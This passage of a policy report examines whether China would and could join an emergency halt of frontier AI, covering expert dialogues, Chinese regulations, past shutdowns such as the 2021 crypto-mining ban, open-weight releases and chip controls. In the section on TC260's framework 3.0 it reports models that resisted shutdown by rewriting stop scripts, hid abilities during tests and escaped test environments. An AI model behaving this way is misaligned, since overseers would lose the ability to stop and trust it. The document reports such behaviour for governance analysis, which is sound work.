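| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
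| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
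| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Wei Kai | Head of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |
| Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |

Wei Kai is probably the signatory closest to the current government, because CAICT is a research body under the industry ministry. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed at any of these four meetings, though those companies' engineers would have to carry out a halt.

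The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. The signatories, who included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level tools for cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They mentioned loss of control only as one of the challenges that would follow. The scientists may have judged cyberattacks more urgent. The two governments also find it easier to agree about criminals and terrorists, so the change of focus brought the dialogue closer to official talks but further from the question of a halt.

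### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is older and concentrates on military AI. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) dates the first round to October 2019 in Beijing. Fu Ying led the Chinese side and John Allen, a retired general, led the American side. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds by June 2026.

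Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They agreed at the start to keep the talks largely out of public view. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, because a country that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners too. The two sides also compiled a glossary of AI terms together.

They also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, and designed them so that players couldn't tell which country was at fault. In some games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone insisted on keeping people in control.

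These games are the closest thing to a joint rehearsal for an AI emergency that either side has publicly described. But the players knew that nobody would lose money or secrets, and they did not have to decide whether to believe a rival. In a real emergency, officials would also want to know whose system had failed, which Schneider deliberately hid.

In *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Brookings claims some credit for the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, saying that five years of these talks laid the groundwork. The dates are consistent with this. In spring 2024, months before the presidents met in Lima, Brookings reported that both teams agreed that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

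However, American diplomats were also pressing China publicly to accept the principle. Brookings does not identify an official who used the dialogue's work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the report by Xiao and colleagues, recounts the Lima agreement without crediting the dialogue. The talks may have helped Chinese officials accept the principle, but the published evidence does not show that they caused the agreement.

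Experts had prepared for the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks still went badly. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who has taken part in the unofficial dialogue throughout, called them "shambolic" and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

The unofficial dialogue has at least continued despite bad US-China relations. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who took part from the start, said in 2025 that new sanctions had made meetings harder but that both teams had carried on. In an emergency, American officials might find these scholars easier to reach than the Chinese government.

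### What four of the participants think

Andrew Yao is perhaps China's most respected computer scientist. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a 2023 paper with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to MIRI, Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

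Of the four, Zeng Yi has the clearest record of supporting a stop. Zeng signed the March 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, in a discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

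The Beijing red lines, which Yao, Zeng and Xue all signed, would ban some kinds of AI system but would not stop AI development in general.

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, said in the same discussion with Sanders that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

Xiao Qian has written about the "existential risks of AI", but mostly studies relations between governments. In an essay written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao asked China and the United States to improve communication about major AI incidents and discuss safety testing. Xiao was particularly worried that a government might mistake a technical failure for an attack, and also asked Washington to stop treating China only as a rival in AI.

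Chinese leaders have not publicly called for a pause or warned that AI might exterminate humanity, so Zeng was not repeating an official position when signing the pause letter. The authorities apparently tolerated the signing, since Zeng spoke about human extinction at the UN Security Council four months later.

Xiao's emphasis changes with the audience. The May 2026 essay lists loss of control among the subjects that American and Chinese experts discuss. Two months later, Xiao wrote an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), which praises China's official initiatives, criticises export controls on chips and does not mention loss of control. Both articles may be sincere, but someone who read only the CGTN article would learn little about Xiao's views beyond support for the government's position.

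### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, several of these people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded to test advanced models.

The fullest account of the China AI Safety and Development Association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and another research centre under the industry ministry. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying are among its leading figures, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible,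 though the exact relationship is unclear.

CnAISDA mainly represents China at international meetings and advises the government. In mid-2025 it showed few signs of taking on domestic duties such as testing models, and it is not a regulator, so it could not order a company to stop. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it at its launch as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body.

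The association has useful expertise. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all test models themselves, and some of their tests cover catastrophic risks. In an emergency, their staff could examine logs from a failing system and tell officials what they found. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this testing is sometimes unclear.

Companies have made voluntary safety commitments under the association's name, but DeepSeek was absent when they renewed them in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance outside China was also uneven. Companies would probably be no better at keeping a voluntary promise to halt unless the government enforced it.

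### What surveys add

Signatures show what a few dozen prominent people think. Two surveys give a rough idea of wider opinion in China, although neither asked about an emergency halt.

In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, Zeng's Center for Long-term AI in Beijing ran an online survey of 566 people in China. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported a six-month pause on all work on giant models. More than 90% wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Respondents chose to take part, and the models they had in mind were far weaker than today's. Still, the result suggests that even people interested enough to answer a survey on the letter mostly preferred rules to a pause.

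In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban, educated and wealthy than the country's population. People who like AI products might resent losing them for a few days, but they might also want the government to stop a system that was causing damage. Chinese leaders would have to decide on a halt before they could measure public opinion.

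Neither survey is representative of Chinese AI researchers. Nor are the IDAIS statements, because the organisers invite people who already want to reduce extreme risks. Other experts are less worried. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper which argued that an AI able to improve itself would by default be catastrophic, but in July 2024 he described human-level AI as a distant possibility. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying doubted that the current approach would ever lead to human-level AI, and Xiao described a "fierce debate" on the question within China. The rapid progress of the past two years may have changed some minds. If Chinese leaders consulted a sceptic first, they might dismiss a true warning.

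### Have the scientists influenced China's leaders?

The best documented case of Chinese scientists influencing policy rests on similar wording in two documents. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry, which Sheehan says Xue Lan chaired, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. Sheehan also says that Chinese academics often have a stronger voice in policy than American academics because they fill the government's advisory bodies. Gao Wen has led a study session on AI for the Politburo.

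Two later events fit the same account. In July 2024, after Yao and others had spoken repeatedly about extreme risks over the previous year, a major Party decision called for a system to oversee AI safety. The decision placed this call near measures on food, medicines and dangerous germs, and mentioned AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan is therefore confident that the Party did not mean censorship, and thinks it meant large-scale threats to public safety. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China the same month to found its own AI safety institute. CnAISDA launched seven months later.

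The first argument against this is that the government had other motives. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being left out of international rules on AI, and the first safety institutes had formed a network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a bid to join these international efforts. Singer and colleagues also think that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. On this view, the scientists succeeded because they offered something the leaders already wanted.

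The scientists also gained little power. Singer and colleagues found that by June 2025 CnAISDA had not turned its international work into substantial safety policy in China, particularly on testing frontier models. By contrast, in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the company's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, who were pressing for faster development. Even the proposal for an alert channel came from an American minister, although Chinese scholars had asked for something similar months earlier.

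The scientists have probably influenced how Chinese leaders talk about AI. There is much less evidence that they have changed major decisions, and none that they have persuaded the leadership to prepare for a halt.

These scientists could still be important in an emergency. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have met Bengio and Russell repeatedly since 2023. If Bengio and Russell examined the evidence and vouched for an American warning, Yao could tell Chinese officials how far to trust their judgement, and his opinion might count for more than a message from an American company. But Chinese leaders would have to think of asking him, and they might well turn to their security agencies first.

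## Whether China can stop AI systems at home

If China's leaders believed a warning and decided to join a halt, they would still have to carry it out. They could probably close the country's public chatbots within hours. Stopping the models that companies train or use internally would be harder, and nobody could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. China has published no plan for halting AI nationwide, so officials would have to rely on laws written for other emergencies.

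The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks central control over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. But Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cautions that neither government appears ready for a real loss of control. There is stronger evidence that China has the power to stop AI than that it has prepared to use that power.

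### Which rules bind

| Text | Status | What it offers in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | A register of public AI services and the power to suspend them |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Binding | Power to restrict network traffic in an area |
| Emergency Response Law, revised 2024 | Binding | Power to ban the use of equipment and suspend businesses |
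| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Directs officials | AI security on a list of areas to monitor |
| Basic Security Requirements, 2025 | Recommended standard | Company plans for security emergencies |
| Emergency Response Guidelines for generative AI, 2025 | Advisory | A scale for grading incidents and steps for handling them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Advisory | Technical ways to stop a system |

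The Interim Measures are the internet regulator's main rules on generative AI. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before release if the model could influence public opinion (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In a halt, officials could use the register to see which public AI services exist and who runs them. But the Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. The country's most capable model might be unreleased, and could therefore be missing from the register.

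In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes the amendment as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers. An older article of the law would be more useful in a halt because it lets officials, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident. Before the law existed, the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet after riots in July 2009 and took about ten months to restore it fully. Cutting off a city would isolate a model running there but not stop it, and would disrupt every other service in the city.

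The Emergency Response Law does not name AI either, but it lets governments ban the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might spread the harm from a disaster or accident. An official could probably treat an escaped AI system as an accident without much legal difficulty.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. One item in a list is weak evidence for this, and the item is about monitoring, not shutting systems down.

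China's reporting rules are stricter. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The rules would probably cover a model that broke into other companies' computers, but they might not cover one that only began to deceive its developers.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the internet regulator, writes the technical standards. Its Basic Security Requirements cover 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unreliable service. The standard is formally voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as a test that companies must pass before offering a model to the public. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs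 and outputs. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 deals with loss of control most fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Companies have no legal duty to follow the framework.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some reading passes a limit, while one-click control lets an operator stop it by hand. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*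 reports that TC260 also advised developers to make sure they can return to an earlier version of a model.

These measures would give each company a way to stop its own systems, but they would not give the government a single way to stop all of them or establish whose order a company should obey.

The committee's advice can become a formal standard quickly. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the advice, and some were in force by the following autumn. Sheehan and Singer note that the finished standards concerned labels for AI-generated content, which is much closer to the regulator's traditional work than circuit breakers are.

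Experts close to the government disagreed about how urgent the problem was. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank later in 2025 acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

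TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the release opened an annual cybersecurity week. The main changes in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) are these:

- It has separate sections on AI agents and on robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.
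- The principle on loss of control now singles out agents, and repeats Xi's July call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.
- The preface describes AI as beginning to improve itself, and asks whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.
- A box describes models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the script meant to stop them. Others hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems.
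- The drafters want research into internationally accepted rules for catastrophic AI risks.

The box on shutdown matters most for a halt. One-click control is of little use if the model can rewrite the code behind the button, and TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes a system harder to interrupt. Operators would then need a switch the model cannot reach, such as the power supply.

This passage is also some evidence against what Graylin heard from people close to the regulators, that "safety" in practice means information control. The committee, which works under the internet regulator, has now described in detail a danger unrelated to political content. But the same document lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, so the regulator's idea of AI safety is still much wider than loss of control.

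Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may treat the advice as a benchmark when they supervise companies. But the tests behind it are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical support centre, said in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the state radio site 央广网, that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and hidden flaws in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

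### The gap in emergency planning

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal first circulated in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese rules require checks before a model's release and reports of incidents, but do little to reduce catastrophic risk during development. The checks mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security flaws, so a model could pass all of them and still be able to copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

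Their main remedy is to require every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a company names dangerous abilities, promises to test for them, and commits in advance to what it will do if a model has them. For example, it might promise to keep a model off the internet if tests show that the model can copy itself to other machines. Regulators would register a model only if its developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. They could use the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests.

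Zhang and colleagues fit their other proposals into the four phases of China's emergency law:

- **Preparation:** direct lines between developers and the authorities, and shared tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Early warning:** data centre operators watch for signs that a model is copying itself.
- **Response:** companies restrict both public and internal access to a dangerous model, and data centres cut off the hardware it needs to spread.
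- **Recovery:** investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, followed by regular exercises that replay past incidents.

The response phase is the closest to an emergency halt, but it receives the least attention. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, and admit that safety policies mainly help with preparation and warning. They do not say who should order a nationwide halt or how China would coordinate one with another country. Restricting internal access would at least cover the unreleased models that the Interim Measures leave out.

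Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024. But Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen developers had published any risk test results.

Early in 2026 Chinese regulators had to deal with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can work through a user's files and accounts on its own. Technology companies and local governments across the country had quickly adopted it. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent could be hijacked or could carry out unauthorised operations. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete important data, and the authorities restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

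This response took weeks and applied to organisations the state already controls. Zhang and colleagues call it swift, but it is only modest evidence of how fast officials could stop an agent everywhere.

### The university entrance examination of 2025

Chinese AI companies have already switched off parts of their products at the same time. In June 2025, about 13 million students sat the *gaokao*, the national university entrance exam. During exam hours, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot AI's Kimi disabled photo recognition, Bloomberg reported. Both apps displayed notices that this was to keep the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but would not answer questions about exam papers. DeepSeek's chatbot also displayed a notice that its service was being restricted, according to The Guardian.

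The companies did not announce any of this. The press learned of it from the apps' messages and students' posts, and did not identify a government order. Fierce competitors are unlikely to have chosen the same few days independently, so the companies had probably received an instruction or knew what the authorities expected.

The case shows that the leading companies can turn off a function for users across the country and will accept a restriction that also binds their rivals. It is poor evidence of how quickly they could act, because everyone knows the exam dates months ahead. The companies also gave up little. They disabled one feature for a few hours a day, kept their data centres running and knew when they could switch the feature back on. In an emergency halt they would have to stop everything without notice, perhaps with no end date.

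### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

The ban on cryptocurrency mining is a harder test, because the government was shutting down miners who wanted to stay in business. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers day and night to earn new coins. Like AI developers, they fill large buildings with chips and use a lot of electricity.

On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. The provinces then acted one by one. On 9 June officials in part of Xinjiang told miners in one industrial zone to shut down by 2 p.m. that day. On 18 June Sichuan, another mining centre, ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. In September the central government formally banned new mining projects nationwide and issued a plan to close existing ones.

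The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the computing power used for Bitcoin mining worldwide:

| Month | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers located miners by their internet addresses, using data from companies that pool miners' work, and a miner in China can appear to be elsewhere by connecting through a foreign server. The researchers doubted that so much mining had stopped and then restarted within weeks. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept mining in secret and become less careful about hiding after the first crackdown.

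A different measure confirms that the ban had a large effect. Anyone can estimate the total computing power behind Bitcoin from how quickly the network adds new records, without knowing where the miners are. This total fell by about half between mid-May and early July, so a large number of machines did shut down.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how much mining survived. Count the world total in May as 100, of which China had 44. By September the world total had recovered to about 85, and China's share of it was 22.3%:

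0.223 × 85 ≈ 19, and 19 ÷ 44 ≈ 43%

On these figures, about two-fifths of China's earlier mining was running four months after the crackdown began. The estimate is uncertain because the Cambridge sample covered less than half of the network, and some of the September mining may have actually stopped and then restarted.

Other miners sent their machines abroad. Between April and August 2021 the American share of mining rose from about 17% to 35%, and Kazakhstan's from about 8% to 18%. Mining also grew again inside China, partly because some provinces had cheap electricity and more data centres than they needed. By October 2025 the country had about 14% of the world total, according to industry figures that Reuters reported.

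Local officials were part of the problem. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave a cryptocurrency mining company subsidies and a reliable power supply. The company used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and Xiao had staff falsify statistics to hide its activity. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The case shows that the central government can punish such officials severely, but also that one of them could hide a huge computing operation for several years.

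### How an AI halt would differ

AI would be easier to stop than Bitcoin mining in some ways. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips with fast connections between them, while a Bitcoin miner can work alone with one machine in a shed. A few well-known companies own most of these chips, and their data centres are too large to hide from the power company. In 2021, large mining sites closed after a local order gave them a few hours to do so. Frontier data centres are more like those sites than like the scattered machines that survived.

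But a halt needs much higher compliance than a mining ban, which is still mostly a success if a tenth of the miners carry on.

*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose that China has a million chips as powerful as the H100 and that a halt misses 2% of them, or 20,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which 16 of these chips would need two years to perform. The 20,000 chips could do it in

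2 years × 16 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0016 years, or about 14 hours.

This assumes the 20,000 chips are in one place and work together. If they were scattered over hundreds of sites, they would be far less useful for training but could still run copies of an existing model.

The mining ban is also weak evidence that China could halt AI systems run by the armed forces, which were not running the Bitcoin mines and do not take orders from the ministries. A halt would be easier to enforce at state laboratories, because the Party appoints their leaders, but officials might not know what unregistered models the laboratories were running.

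Local governments have more reason to protect AI than they had to protect Bitcoin mining. Central officials had regarded mining as wasteful for years, but the current Five-Year Plan treats the spread of AI as a main route to development. The News International reports that local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. A three-day halt would hardly hurt a city that has paid for a data centre. If the halt lasted for months, the city would be left with debts on an idle building, and its officials might be tempted to do what Xiao did. Hospitals, factories and government offices also depend on AI services and would ask for exemptions, which nobody did for Bitcoin.

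Models that companies have already released are the hardest to stop. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that users can remove their safeguards, and TC260 observes that nobody can repair every copy at once. According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Chinese officials could therefore reach the most dangerous copies at home through the data centres, but not the smaller models on people's own computers. Copies of Qwen or DeepSeek on American or European servers would keep running until governments there ordered them shut down.

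### Moves in 2026 to limit open-weight releases

A halt would be easier to carry out if China released fewer of its strongest models, because a halt cannot undo a release. Webster, who edits DigiChina, has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, by law or by other means. By August 2026 it had not done so, even for Kimi K3, which attempted cyberattacks in American and British government tests despite its safeguards. Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, and thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI could help make a biological weapon might change their minds.

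Companies sometimes hold models back for their own reasons. Earlier in the year, Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably to bring customers to its cloud business. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

The government's steps so far target exports, not open release as such. Its July discussions about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One stated purpose was to prevent misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating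 malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

The proposed controls have wide exceptions. They would apply when a company installs a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use a model through a website or app. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and companies would get simpler licences for exporting open-source technology. Public consultation ended on 15 November. As an interim measure, exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal.

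Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called the controls "not the end of open weight". Z.ai's release of its GLM-5.3 model supports that view. The company released the model in stages, and by 22 October, within a week of the proposal, anyone could download the weights. Beijing may eventually choose a middle course. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a possible system of "tiered governance", which would presumably allow most releases and restrict the riskiest.

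Registering exports may be more useful for a halt than banning them. If companies have to report which restricted models they install abroad, Chinese officials will have at least a partial list of the foreign installations they would need to stop. But the controls are weak evidence that China would cooperate, because a government that cared only about keeping its technology from rivals would also have adopted them.

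Another reason Beijing has waited, Webster suggests, is that officials may believe they would have time to block the next Chinese release. Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, and several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. If an American laboratory lost control of a model, holding back unreleased Chinese models would be among the easiest requests for Beijing to grant, because it would take a few telephone calls and no running system would have to stop.

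## What China would gain and lose by halting

Chinese leaders would use their power to stop AI only if they expected a halt to leave China, or the Party, better off than carrying on. They would weigh the danger of continuing against what they would give up by halting, which depends largely on how far China trails the United States in AI and whether American companies really stopped too.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

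Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between two and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Every leading model on that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

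Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seemed to contradict these figures in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It did much worse at hacking, which matters more in an emergency. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28 or 29. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in browser software. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 never did.

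Later evidence fits a gap of about half a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Chinese experts tend to estimate a smaller gap between Chinese and American AI. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University puts it at two to three months. The same article cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models score about 3% below American ones, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But models with similar average scores can still differ widely on the hardest tasks. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the government research body CAICT, told the newspaper that Chinese models were still weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

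The gap may be about to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, and points to export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so nobody outside the companies knows the true gap.

### Chips and the November export controls

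China is much further behind in compute. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China, although the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

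China's own chips will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and export controls keep its manufacturing partner from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

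In May 2026, the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls told exporters to keep seeking licences before supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to another country (BIS 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

The November rule is meant to close that gap. It restricts remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that rent out computing power, and new licence requirements for five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia,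 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November, as Trump was setting off for China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day.

The controls make defecting from a halt less tempting, because they limit how much Chinese developers could achieve by continuing to work. But they also make a halt look like another measure to keep China behind. The United States could offer to relax some of the controls if China stopped its systems, but American officials have so far kept the controls out of the AI talks.

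### AI Plus and the five-year plan

Beijing's economic plans depend more on using AI widely than on building the most capable model. Under the AI Plus programme, which it launched in August 2025, the State Council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in areas including science, industry, health care and government.

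The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the programme. In their recommendations for the plan, Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds signs in the plan that China may also push harder for human-level AI.

A halt to training would hardly affect the AI Plus targets for months, because factories and hospitals mostly need models that already exist. Chinese leaders might therefore be fairly willing to stop training but resist switching off models already in use, which is the more urgent step in an emergency. They could reduce the disruption by letting businesses fall back on older, weaker models.

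### What open-weight models do for China abroad

Open-weight models help China compete abroad despite its shortage of chips, because foreign users run them on their own hardware. They are also cheap. Axios reports that Kimi K3 costs 40% less to use than the Anthropic model ranked just below it. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open AI reinforces China's industrial dominance. Low prices attract users around the world, whose use of the models helps Chinese developers improve them.

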